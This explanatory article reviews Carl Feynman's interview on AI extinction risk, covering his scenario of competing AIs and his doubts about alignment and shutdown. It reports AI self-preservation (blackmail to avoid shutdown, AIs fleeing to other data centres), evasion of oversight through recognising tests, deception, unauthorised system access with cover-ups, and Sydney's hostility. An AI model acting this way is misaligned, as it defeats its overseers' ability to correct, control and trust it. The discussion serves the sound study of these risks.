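# Carl Feynman's Doom Debates interview on human extinction from AI

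## Who Carl Feynman is and how he came to expect disaster

Carl Feynman, a son of the physicist Richard Feynman, is an American computer engineer who thinks that advanced AI could well wipe out humanity. He explained why in a 57-minute interview with Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who released it on 4 July 2025. They recorded it at LessOnline 2025, a conference for writers and readers of rationalist blogs. Rationalists are a loose community with a long-standing interest in sound reasoning and the dangers of AI. The video of the main conversation failed, so most of the interview is audio only. Shapira also published a full transcript.

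In the episode's listing, Doom Debates' *Carl Feynman, AI Engineer & Son of Richard Feynman* (2025), Shapira says the show aims to raise mainstream awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI" and make room for high-quality debate about it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people in all kinds of mental work. Shapira largely shares Feynman's view, and in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* he explained how a 50% estimate of catastrophe informs his choices. But he also put to Feynman several objections he had gathered from other guests.

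Feynman argues mainly that AI far more capable than any person may drive humanity to extinction, in a process lasting about ten years. He expects the danger to come mostly from many AIs competing for the same resources, and he put the probability of doom at 43%.

### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the most capable humans at nearly all mental work. Feynman stresses speed and numbers as much as cleverness. He asked Shapira to imagine a thousand people living inside one person's head and thinking a hundred times faster, with diplomats and comedy writers drafting everything the person says.

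Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Nobody would need to work at it if intelligence brought good values with it, but the orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A system built to raise a company's sales might understand human suffering in detail and still pursue only sales. It would also have convergent instrumental goals, which are aims such as gaining resources and staying in operation that help with almost any final goal. More money and more computers would help it sell, and it would sell nothing once switched off. While people could still switch it off, good behaviour would serve its goal best. The treacherous turn is the point at which an AI that behaved well while weak stops doing so because nobody can stop it any longer.

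Foom is a very fast rise of one AI to overwhelming power through self-improvement. A program might rewrite its own code, become a better programmer, and use that skill to rewrite itself again. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in late 2008 whether this was likely. An AI that rose this way could become a singleton, a single agent that controls the world. In a multipolar outcome, many powerful AIs compete instead. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AIs take over economic, political and cultural roles, with no single moment of takeover. For example, shareholders might still receive dividends long after their firm's AI managers had stopped following their instructions.

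P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. People define doom differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate for extinction and a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for things going "really, really badly". Feynman defines doom as humanity's disappearance within the next generation.

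### An engineer among the optimists

Feynman has a bachelor's degree in philosophy and linguistics and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science, both from MIT. In his profile on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, he lists his fields of work as electronics, computer architecture, optics, robotics and software. He told Shapira that he had designed chips, built large computers and robots, and done "various kinds of AI". Shapira introduced him as having spent four and a half decades in AI engineering. That is probably too generous, since Feynman was born in 1962 and, by his own account, AI was one of several kinds of work he did.

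The computer designer Daniel Hillis independently supports the early part of this story in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine*, published in *Physics Today* in 1989. He recalls that Carl was one of the MIT undergraduates who helped with his thesis project, a planned machine for commonsense reasoning made of a million tiny computers joined in a network. The project became the Connection Machine, and a company grew up around it. The first version had only 64,000 processors. The chips on which companies now train AI use the same basic approach, with many simple processors working at once.

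Around 1992 Feynman discovered the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists who hoped to transform human life through technologies like nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He enjoyed their company and often argued with them. In *TECHNOCRACY*, Feynman (1997) made fun of a forgotten movement of the 1930s, then imagined the last Extropian, around 2060, still trying to get the point across to a world that had moved on.

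His view of catastrophe in those years was nearly the opposite of his present one. In August 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later coined the terms orthogonality thesis and treacherous turn, pressed him on whether one power could get far enough ahead in self-copying nanomachines to overrun everyone else. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Feynman (1997) replied that the simplest self-reproducing bacterium seemed to need about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. The first program he knew of on that scale, IBM's OS/360, had taken 5,000 person-years. He argued that each stage of the technology would therefore take thousands of person-years of expert labour, and that nobody could assemble such resources in secret. He also saw no reason for a stronger power to exterminate a weaker one, since nanotechnology would make everything cheap and leave little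 worth conquering.

Bostrom had also suggested that superintelligence might arrive first and do a thousand years of genius-level work in a short time, in which case the technology would mature almost instantly. Feynman replied, "I entirely agree." His optimism therefore already depended on humans doing the engineering.

Feynman met Eliezer Yudkowsky in the same decade. Yudkowsky would become the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, but at the time Feynman knew him only as a fellow member of a mailing list. Feynman took him for a graduate student and later found out that he was a teenager. The list was very probably the Extropians' list, which Yudkowsky mentions subscribing to in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996). Yudkowsky was then in a hurry to see smarter-than-human minds exist. In *Interim purpose* (1996), he passed on to the list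 a letter from a reader who objected to the goal of reaching the "Singularity", the transformation such minds would bring about, as soon as possible.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had a plan to build an AI, and Feynman discussed by phone whether to join. He was enthusiastic for a while, until his wife talked him out of it. Yudkowsky was already considering the risks. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. At this stage, the danger seemed to consist of faults that good designers could avoid.

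Feynman recalls that he and Yudkowsky would notice something that might go wrong, resolve to avoid it, and then notice something else, until they faced a "whole cloudy sky" of possible failures. Around 2003 he concluded that doom was possible and should be taken seriously, though he gave that date from memory more than twenty years later. He kept working in AI because he thought the danger was far in the future and AI would do good in the meantime.

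### Sydney and the end of his AI work

Microsoft's chatbot persuaded him that the danger was much nearer. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat feature that ran on a model from OpenAI (Microsoft, 2023). Disturbing conversations began to circulate within days. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts the most famous one, in which the chatbot's replies to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose gave its name as Sydney, professed love for him and expressed a wish to escape from the search engine.

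Feynman told Shapira that Sydney "was really trying to do bad things" and that only "complete incompetence" had prevented it. He reasoned that a slightly smarter version would be "pretty doomy". He went to his employer, which did large-scale data processing for companies, and offered to keep working on anything except the AI parts. The employer agreed. His offer is some evidence that he means what he says, although he does not seem to have given up much.

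In a forum comment he places Sydney in 2022, which is a little too early for the events he describes. Microsoft was running earlier versions by then, and told reporters that it had begun tests in India in late 2020. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* quotes a claim from inside Microsoft that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without complaint. But Mollman describes at least one complaint, which Ben Schmidt of the information-mapping firm Nomic had spotted on Microsoft's support forum. In the post, dated 23 November 2022, a user in India reported abuse similar to what later made the news, though *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Few people outside the test markets knew about any of this, and Feynman speaks of the time "when Bing came out", so his withdrawal almost certainly dates from 2023.

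Feynman had expected that a small gain in intelligence would make a system like Sydney dangerous. OpenAI and its competitors then released considerably more capable models. Commenting in October 2024 on his decision to quit, he thought in hindsight that his alarm had been premature and that he could safely have continued for two more years.

Other people worried about AI drew more limited conclusions from Sydney at the time. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training text and had probably not developed goals of its own. In a comment under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that Sydney behaved as it did because it was an early GPT-4, hurriedly adapted with sample dialogues and without reinforcement learning from human feedback. That stage of training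 uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it towards more cooperative ones. Gwern later added that this had been confirmed. Microsoft thought very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length.

If Gwern was right, Sydney was hostile largely because its training had skipped a stage, and a smarter model trained with that stage would not necessarily have been worse. If so, Feynman's step from "a little smarter" to doom looks weak. Karnofsky was still worried by the episode because companies were rushing products to customers without knowing why the products behaved as they did, a concern that applies whether or not Sydney was trying to do anything. He also thought that an AI acting out a story could be dangerous, and that the ease of correcting such behaviour might falsely reassure people.

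### What his credentials are worth

To establish his guest's authority, Shapira brought up an online argument from about a year earlier. A leader of the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had claimed under the pseudonym Beff Jezos that nobody could understand AI doom without a deep background in seven technical subjects. Feynman had answered that he knew them all. In the interview he could recall only two of the subjects, thermodynamics and topos theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but he repeated that the case for doom "checks out in accordance with all those theories".

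This is a fair reply to Beff Jezos, because one well-informed person who fears AI is enough to answer the charge that only ignorance of certain subjects makes people fear it. It does much less to show that the fear is correct. An argument can "check out" against thermodynamics because the events it describes would break no physical law, but a future in which people keep control of AI would break none either. Thermodynamics limits how much computing a planet can host, but it doesn't determine whether anyone loses control of the computers. Feynman did not tell Shapira which theory bears on which step of the argument, and it is hard to think of a step where topos theory would be relevant.

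His experience does help with particular premises. He has built robots and designed chips, so he is better placed than most commentators to judge whether machines could run factories without people, or how much a mind would gain from running faster and in many copies. His opinion that these things are feasible deserves some weight. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how AI companies train their systems and how governments respond, and he claims no special insight into either. When Shapira asked what powerful people now believed about AI, Feynman said he was not a politician and declined to guess.

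One of Feynman's old predictions suggests how much engineering knowledge can help a forecaster. In July 1997 Feynman (1997), in *thechnology: optimists and pessimists*, argued that exponential growth in a technology tends to end without warning, as it had for American canals, railways and air travel. Each new generation of computer chip factory cost twice as much as the last, and within three generations a single factory would cost more than the $10 billion or so that he thought one venture could raise. He concluded that the fastest Pentium might stay at 500 megahertz for decades. Intel introduced a Pentium of twice that speed in 2000. Clock speeds did level off a few years later, but at several thousand megahertz, and because of heat rather than finance. Feynman had hedged his prediction, and the general rule behind it was sound, but he was wrong about both the limit and its cause. He knew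 the chip industry from the inside and had decades of figures to work from, whereas forecasters of superintelligence have no such record.

Feynman reached his conclusion only partly on his own, although Shapira also presented him as one more person who had arrived at it independently. He worked through the problem in Yudkowsky's company and came close to joining Yudkowsky's project, so his agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. But he differs from Yudkowsky on how disaster is likely to happen. Yudkowsky has concentrated on a single AI that rises suddenly to power, while Feynman thinks it more likely that many AIs will fight over resources until no room remains for people.

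## How competing AIs and their factories could crowd people out

Feynman's scenario requires AIs that can run an economy better than people can, but they need not be smarter than people. He told Shapira that AIs could exceed humans in speed, numbers and ease of reproduction, and that these advantages would be "quite disruptive" even at human intelligence. The thousand people in his thought experiment, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in a calendar year. They could do all the work that went into IBM's OS/360, which he used as a yardstick in 1997, in about 18 days.

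That figure assumes that the work divides perfectly, which never happens on large projects, and physical processes such as cooling molten steel take just as long however fast the AI thinks. But Feynman expects many such minds, each able to copy itself quickly, so a shortage of experts, the main reason for his old optimism, would no longer be a constraint.

### From the prairie to the apartment block

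Feynman imagines Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI each training a superintelligence, with slightly different desires. Some of these desires come from the owners and others arise unintentionally in training. Whatever an AI wants, it needs materials, energy and space, so the AIs compete for them. They build robots, which build more robots, dig mines and put up factories. Feynman said, "When the elephants fight, the mice cry," meaning that this competition could harm people even if no AI hates them or disobeys its owner.

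The AIs begin with cheap land, such as Oklahoma prairie or New Mexico desert, and cover it with factories, solar cells, launch pads and data centres. As they expand, dearer land also becomes worth more to them than to whoever owns it. People move closer and closer together until they all live in city apartments, perhaps luxurious ones, and depend on deliveries from "the mysterious robot suburbs". Then one day the deliveries stop. (Feynman thinks AIs might also persuade people to have no children, which would clear the land more quietly.)

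Most of this would look like ordinary commerce, and the people who sold their land would profit at first. The last step needs the most explaining, because people would still own the firms that supplied them. Shapira asked why the owners couldn't call the chief executive and insist. Feynman answered that by then the AI chief executive would have built a better one, a hostile takeover would have followed, and the company would be run by a fourth-generation successor that spoke no English and didn't much care what its owners thought.

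Every handover in that story could be legal. But each new manager has to inherit the commitment to human owners, and small losses accumulate. If the commitment had a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it would have only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty. AIs might replace one another far more often than human executives do. A careful AI might prevent this accumulation by checking its successor and repairing any drift, a possibility Feynman did not discuss. He did offer a hopeful comparison with religion. People have worked for centuries to explain why God, who in his view does not exist, is in charge of the world, and AIs might keep up a similar belief in human ownership, though he doubted that a superintelligence would stay fooled.

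### Usefulness and power

Shapira had described the problem in economic terms, saying that people with nothing to sell gradually lose their place. Feynman replied that economics "is not really fundamental" and that power is. He argued that people who produced nothing could stay in charge as long as they could destroy things the AIs needed. He thinks people are already losing that ability, because the AIs have good defences.

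Feynman knew two works from 2025 that approach the problem from the economic side. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them content, and many such governments neglect them. AI labour would give states and companies the same kind of income. But oil states differ. Oman's rulers expanded public services rapidly, and scholars attribute welfare states like Oman's partly to fear of revolt, which fits Feynman's point about power. Norway fits it less well, because it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and those institutions went on sharing the wealth without any threat of revolt. Drago and Laine think Norway's path would be hard to repeat, and expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt much less of a threat.

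They also stop short of Feynman's conclusion. When a LessWrong reader complained that *The Intelligence Curse* avoided the subject of extinction, the reply was that its arguments work with "merely catastrophic risks".

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues come closer to Feynman's view. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run. Governments rely on taxpayers and on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Once AIs do the work of these people, governments have much less reason to respond to votes and protests. Attempts to fix this can also backfire. For instance, if the state supports everyone with taxes on AI profits, people depend on a state that no longer needs them.

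Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain necessities. Absolute disempowerment could come about in one way that Feynman describes, with AIs outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction without any coordinated attempt to seize power.

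*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a milder future than the one Feynman expects, "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their relative influence but keep their legal rights. This definition excludes a future in which AIs heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive. Feynman doubts that disempowerment would stay peaceful, because the factories would keep multiplying.

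### How fast machines could copy themselves

In August 2024, the year before the interview, Feynman described a machine called the Autofac in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*. It is a metal shed one metre across that weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall uses miniature machinist's tools, and an AI in a distant data centre directs it. The robot can build another Autofac from 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

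He started from an estimate that one machinist would need about a year to make all the machines in a machine shop. To get this figure he treated the price of the machines, less the cost of the steel, as payment for labour. A professional machinist agreed with the result, which Feynman called weak evidence. He then adjusted it three times:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

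The tools are a fifth of the usual size, so at normal cutting speeds they finish a part in a fifth of the time. The robot works without breaks, which makes it another four times faster, but it is clumsier than a person, so Feynman doubled the total time. At ten doublings a year, one machine becomes about a thousand (2¹⁰) after one year and about a billion (2³⁰) after three.

The Autofac's advantage comes almost entirely from how quickly it copies itself. Feynman compared it with a full-sized robotic machine shop that copies itself in 25 weeks. After two years there would be 50,000 tonnes of Autofacs and only 100 tonnes of machine shops.

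He proposed putting the billion machines on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic and running them on wind. At his figure of 3 kilowatts each, they would use 3 million megawatts, close to all the electricity the world now generates. Spread over the 400,000 square kilometres he set aside, that is 7.5 watts per square metre, while large wind farms yield perhaps 2. The wind could therefore power only roughly a quarter of a billion machines. At his rate of growth, they would reach that limit only ten weeks before they would otherwise have reached a billion.

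A more serious objection concerns the parts that an Autofac cannot make. Feynman planned to add steel mills and windmills, but every new machine would still need about a kilogram of imported electronics, insulation and other supplies. Several commenters argued that these imports make up a small fraction of the weight but a large fraction of the effort, and that even 1980s computer chips require dozens of exotic, very pure chemicals. Feynman agreed that the imported parts were worth far more per kilogram than the steel, but answered that he had always planned to import them.

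That answer makes the design workable but doesn't justify the growth rate. The final doubling, from half a billion machines to a billion, would use about 500 million sets of electronics in five weeks, roughly four times the rate at which the world's factories make smartphones. To reach a billion Autofacs in three years, somebody would have to multiply the electronics industry's output too, and the five-week figure doesn't account for the time that would take.

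One commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its metalworking. People there still changed worn cutting tools and cleared tangles of metal shavings. Feynman answered that the solution to each problem could be shared with every machine, so calls for help might fall faster than the number of machines rose. He admitted this was "a hope and only a hope".

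Feynman wanted AI below human level to run the Autofac, so that people could have material abundance without superintelligence and would feel less pressure to build it. Yet later in the same discussion he wrote that the plan was probably infeasible unless the controlling AI was "near or above AGI". If so, the Autofac could do little to relieve that pressure, because it would need AI already close to the kind he fears. It works better as an illustration of what a superintelligence might do with a machine shop.

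When Shapira asked in the interview whether the takeover would be over in less than a year, Feynman said it would take "10 years or so", much longer than three years. The transcript's punctuation leaves the starting point unclear, but he most likely meant ten years from the arrival of superintelligence. Thirty doublings in ten years would mean one every four months, more than three times slower than the Autofac. Superintelligences would also start with more than a single shed. If they began with 1% of the world's industry, they could match all of today's industry within ten years by doubling every eighteen months. His estimate therefore does not depend on the Autofac's five-week doubling, but it does require industry to grow far faster than it ever has.

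### Seventeen firms and the oxygen

Feynman told Shapira that competition between AIs makes things worse, though many people hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check, as competing companies do. If 17 firms each want a little more oxygen, a firm that takes some gets the whole benefit while the damage falls on everyone. A firm that holds back leaves more for its rivals, so they all keep taking oxygen until nobody can breathe the air.

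Human companies face the same temptation with fisheries and clean air, and governments sometimes restrain them. Rival AIs might also agree on limits to protect things they all need. But machines don't breathe, so the AIs would have no reason to protect oxygen unless people could insist on it.

The oxygen example is weak as a forecast. Every million molecules of air include about 209,000 oxygen molecules, and burning fossil fuels removes about 4 of them a year. To halve the oxygen in ten years, industry would have to burn fuel about 2,600 times as fast as it does now, and the heat would kill people first.

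Heat is the more realistic danger. Shapira brought up an extreme version, Yudkowsky's argument that AIs would run the Earth at the highest temperature at which it could still radiate away its waste heat. Feynman agreed and pictured a planet painted black at 300°C, with its atmosphere pumped into cans because a bare surface radiates better.

A black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300°C, or 573 K, that comes to about 6,100 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's whole surface, the total is 3.1 × 10¹⁸ watts, about 18 times the sunlight the planet intercepts. Solar panels on Earth could not supply that much, so Feynman assumed fusion reactors, with data centres between them.

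This is about 150,000 times the power that humanity uses today, and ordinary silicon chips fail well below 300°C. But people would die long before the planet got that hot. After only ten doublings, power use would be about a thousand times today's, and the waste heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. Feynman added that AIs could kill everyone without touching the Earth, by building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. A shell inside the Earth's orbit would cut off the sunlight, and the heat from a shell outside it would overheat the planet.

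### One AI or many

Feynman expects many AIs, though he does not rule out Yudkowsky's singleton, a single AI that would kill everyone at the same moment. When Shapira suggested that tiny self-copying machines could speed everything up, Feynman conceded that the AIs might fight over resources "on a timescale of days instead of years". He said that forecasters forget things because they are less clever than a superintelligence.

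The Autofac arithmetic is relevant to this disagreement, though Feynman did not apply it there. If factories double every five weeks, an AI that starts a year before its nearest rival has a thousand times as many machines when the rival begins, and could probably prevent any contest. If they double every eighteen months, the same head start gives it only about 1.6 times as many. Feynman's expectation of many AIs therefore fits his ten-year estimate much better than his machine that doubles in five weeks. Very fast growth would favour Yudkowsky's picture, unless rivals could steal the leader's designs or a chip shortage slowed the leader down.

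### Whether trade or property law would protect people

Some scholars think law could stop the process, especially if there are many AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that companies now own their AIs and may switch them off or retrain them at will. An AI with different goals therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first, although both sides would lose heavily in a fight. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, because each side could then expect to gain more from years of trade than from victory.

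This depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Trade can therefore benefit both sides, but people may still earn too little to live on. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much sunny land would yield around 20 kilowatts, enough to run six or seven Autofacs. To outbid those Autofacs for the land in a free market, a person would have to do work worth more than theirs. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that such rights are no panacea.

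Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* doesn't rely on human labour. Assadi argues that people could live on rents and dividends, and that AIs would leave human property alone out of concern for their own. The other 49 American states could similarly seize Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, by changing the law or by fighting a war they would easily win. Assadi's explanation for why they don't is that everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

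Daniel Filan questioned this in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), suggesting that AIs could cut off only those who produced nothing. Assadi replied that today's best AIs will one day be obsolete and would not want a rule that lets others dispose of the useless. They might also refuse to work for any AI that broke the peace. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI dominates or if AIs coordinate almost perfectly, so it is a better answer to Feynman than to Yudkowsky.

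It is strongest against the last step of Feynman's scenario, because a fourth-generation AI manager would have a selfish reason to keep paying its human shareholders, whether or not it cared about them. History supports it only partly. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, whom the United States government expelled from their land even though they had treaties with it and had taken up modern farming. He considers the decision damaging to the United States and arguably irrational, since it made other tribes distrust American promises. But white Americans kept buying land and investing in it, apparently without fearing that they would be next. When the difference between two groups is obvious, as it is between humans and AIs, the group that isn't targeted may feel secure.

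Property rights would also do little to prevent the earlier steps. The AIs in Feynman's scenario buy the prairie at a fair price, and people who own no land or shares have no such property to protect. No one owns the oxygen or the temperature of the air. To keep the planet habitable, people would need to limit pollution and heat, and they would need enough power to enforce those limits on AIs that don't need a habitable planet, so Feynman's claim about power applies here too.

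People have most of that power at the start, and Feynman says little about how they would use it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios in general, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for showing society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that people who see a threat coming organise, and their reaction changes what happens next. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion against such resistance. In Feynman's scenario, families move from the prairie to the city without a fight, although ranchers, voters and armies would have years to object while there were still few factories.

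## Why he doubts that alignment or an off switch would save us

People who objected to the spread of factories could build AIs that wanted humanity to survive, or switch off the ones that didn't. Feynman has become more hopeful about the first option. He told Shapira that alignment looked "a lot more possible than I imagined", and that he was impressed by how far AI had come without going badly wrong. He had not expected chatbots like Anthropic's Claude to discuss morality so well.

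Some specialists share this mixture of relief and worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably choose the considered values of an older Claude model over those of a typical person. He was still very worried about later systems.

### Good advice and good conduct

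Shapira asked Feynman to suppose that within two years Claude gave better moral advice than any professor. Feynman replied that what matters is how an AI behaves. He said Claude had seemed to care about morality so far, but might not really care "when push comes to shove".

Experiments at Anthropic partly answer him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in 22% of these tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more such examples lowered it to about 1%.

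Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI only advised users facing ethical dilemmas, improved the model's own conduct just as well. At least in these tests, good answers and good conduct were more closely linked than Feynman suggested.

The improvement has limits, however, and a model that gives excellent ethical advice can evidently still do things its makers forbid. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned attacks by Claude and other AIs on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

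Feynman worried that even an AI whose conduct matched its advice would leave some people worse off once it went from answering theoretical questions, which can please everybody, to getting things done. He thought a system very good at accomplishing things would be "even better at squishing people".

This doesn't follow from ability alone. Someone planning a railway may have to run it through a farm, but a better planner can route it through fewer farms and compensate the farmers properly. Greater ability makes the harm worse only if the planner, or whoever gives the orders, cares too little about the farmers. So a lot depends on whose values the AI has.

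### Whether Feynman changed his objection

Shapira raised a hope he had heard from researchers at AI companies, who expect to build friendly AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and set millions of copies to work on alignment. Feynman did not deny that this might succeed technically, but he answered that the builders would also want their AI aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, the Republican Party or OpenAI.

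Shapira thought this was a new objection. The two had just discussed a future in which people and a friendly Claude train a more powerful AI by rewarding it for results. Nobody understands what the training has produced, and the new AI cheats, like a genie that grants a wish in a disastrous way. That problem was technical, but now Feynman seemed to be saying that people could solve it and would then disagree about values.

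Feynman said the suggestion confused him. He explained that some people would give Claude good values while others built systems with different values, including some "random values" that nobody had chosen. These systems would not cooperate, and their competition for resources would squeeze people out.

He had not really changed his position, since rivalry between AIs had been part of his story from the beginning. But he didn't fully answer Shapira either. The Communist Party, the Republican Party and OpenAI disagree about a lot, but they all want people to stay alive. Feynman conceded that if all the AIs wanted this too, "maybe we wouldn't get squashed". Later he said that if people managed to keep AIs aligned up to superintelligence, things would mostly turn out well. So by his own account, differences in values between AIs would not usually kill us if alignment worked.

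The remaining values are ones that nobody chose. Feynman's example was that Claude, when asked for a random number, picks from a small set of favourites for reasons nobody knows. This quirk is harmless, but it shows that training can produce preferences nobody intended. He could also have used his oxygen example here, since it doesn't depend on the firms having different values.

The hope that AIs could do alignment research has gained some support since the interview. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used public tests to improve it. The best results beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods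 also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

A test could measure each of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues note that automated research is more dangerous when a person has to judge the result, because the person may miss the AI's mistakes. Deciding whether a superintelligence can be trusted would probably require that kind of human judgment.

### Why intelligence need not bring kindness or honesty

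Feynman told Shapira that higher intelligence doesn't have to bring higher morality, a fairly modest use of the orthogonality thesis. This is compatible with companies training AIs to behave well, and he thought they had "done a pretty good job" so far. He allowed that universal moral principles might exist, but said people don't know them or how to find them. A superintelligence might not look for them, or might ignore what it found.

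He combined the thesis with convergent instrumental goals, which would lead even AIs with very different aims to compete for resources. Neither idea shows how likely training is to produce a dangerous goal. That depends on the methods companies use and how well those methods keep working as AIs improve.

He took a similar view of deception, which he regarded as an ordinary part of dealing with people. A diplomat pays attention to the impression each sentence makes, and he expected any AI that has to operate in the world to do the same. Feynman argued that for the speaker there is "no fundamental difference between honesty and deception", because both are ways of getting a result. An AI trained only for results would therefore lie whenever lying worked better. He thought AIs were still fairly bad at lying but would improve.

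Companies can also reward honesty and look for signs of trouble inside a model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes. Such methods are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

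Feynman once thought of controlling an AI by finding the pattern in its internal activity that changed when people were watching, then fixing that pattern in place so that the AI always felt watched. He came to think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise it had a delusion and find a way around it.

Shapira also asked about the argument by Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, that an AI that is as curious as possible would be the best outcome for humanity. Feynman supposed that such an AI might keep people because they are interesting, but wondered why it wouldn't rearrange their atoms into something more interesting. Mike Israetel, an earlier guest, had argued that billions of living people are the most complex thing ever to exist, and that an AI could leave them alone because it had so many other planets to use.

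Feynman at first said Israetel might be right. When Shapira protested, he reduced this to "a tiny sliver" of probability. He thought an AI could build things more complicated than people, but those things would lack humanity's thousands of years of history. People would have to hope the AI was interested in history, and even then it might be satisfied with archives and a small population. Curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness either, since biologists who are curious about fruit flies breed them for experiments.

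### The Claude score that fell to zero

In a comment under the interview's transcript, Feynman wrote that he had become more worried because the measured rate at which Claude proposed "evil courses of action" had risen gradually over several versions and then dropped to zero. He said the rate dropped because Claude had become clever enough to know when people were testing it. He had predicted this in about 2002 and found it "creepy" to see it happen.

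He did not name the version, but it was very probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. A researcher gives the same explanation in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that the model had simply detected when it was being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues offer another explanation for at least part of the drop: Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in the blackmail test. They credit this training with bringing the model's blackmail rate close to zero. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Both explanations could be true, since training on invented dilemmas might also teach a model to recognise them.

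Either way, the zero was little evidence of how Claude would behave elsewhere. But a model that recognises a test would not necessarily have misbehaved if it had thought the situation was real. Anthropic investigated this in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model. When researchers weakened the model's internal signs that it suspected a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases, so Feynman was at least partly right about the cause.

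His explanation accounts less easily for the later improvements. Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so those models could not have read about it. They might still have guessed that the situations were artificial.

A treacherous turn would require an AI to make the same kind of distinction, between situations where it could get away with something and ones where it couldn't. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations "dangerous inputs" if an AI really could succeed in going rogue in them. He would begin by making sure that the AI follows instructions in safe situations. But people can't safely use trial and error to find out whether this good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.

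### Who would press the off switch

Shapira asked why people couldn't just switch the AIs off. Feynman answered that nobody can make that decision for all of them. The AIs run in different data centres, each with its own switch, usually a big lever on the wall in a room that outsiders can't enter. If somebody pulled one lever, the AI would move to another data centre before it lost power. If a chief executive ordered the company to stop, the board would hire a replacement who wanted to keep the company going.

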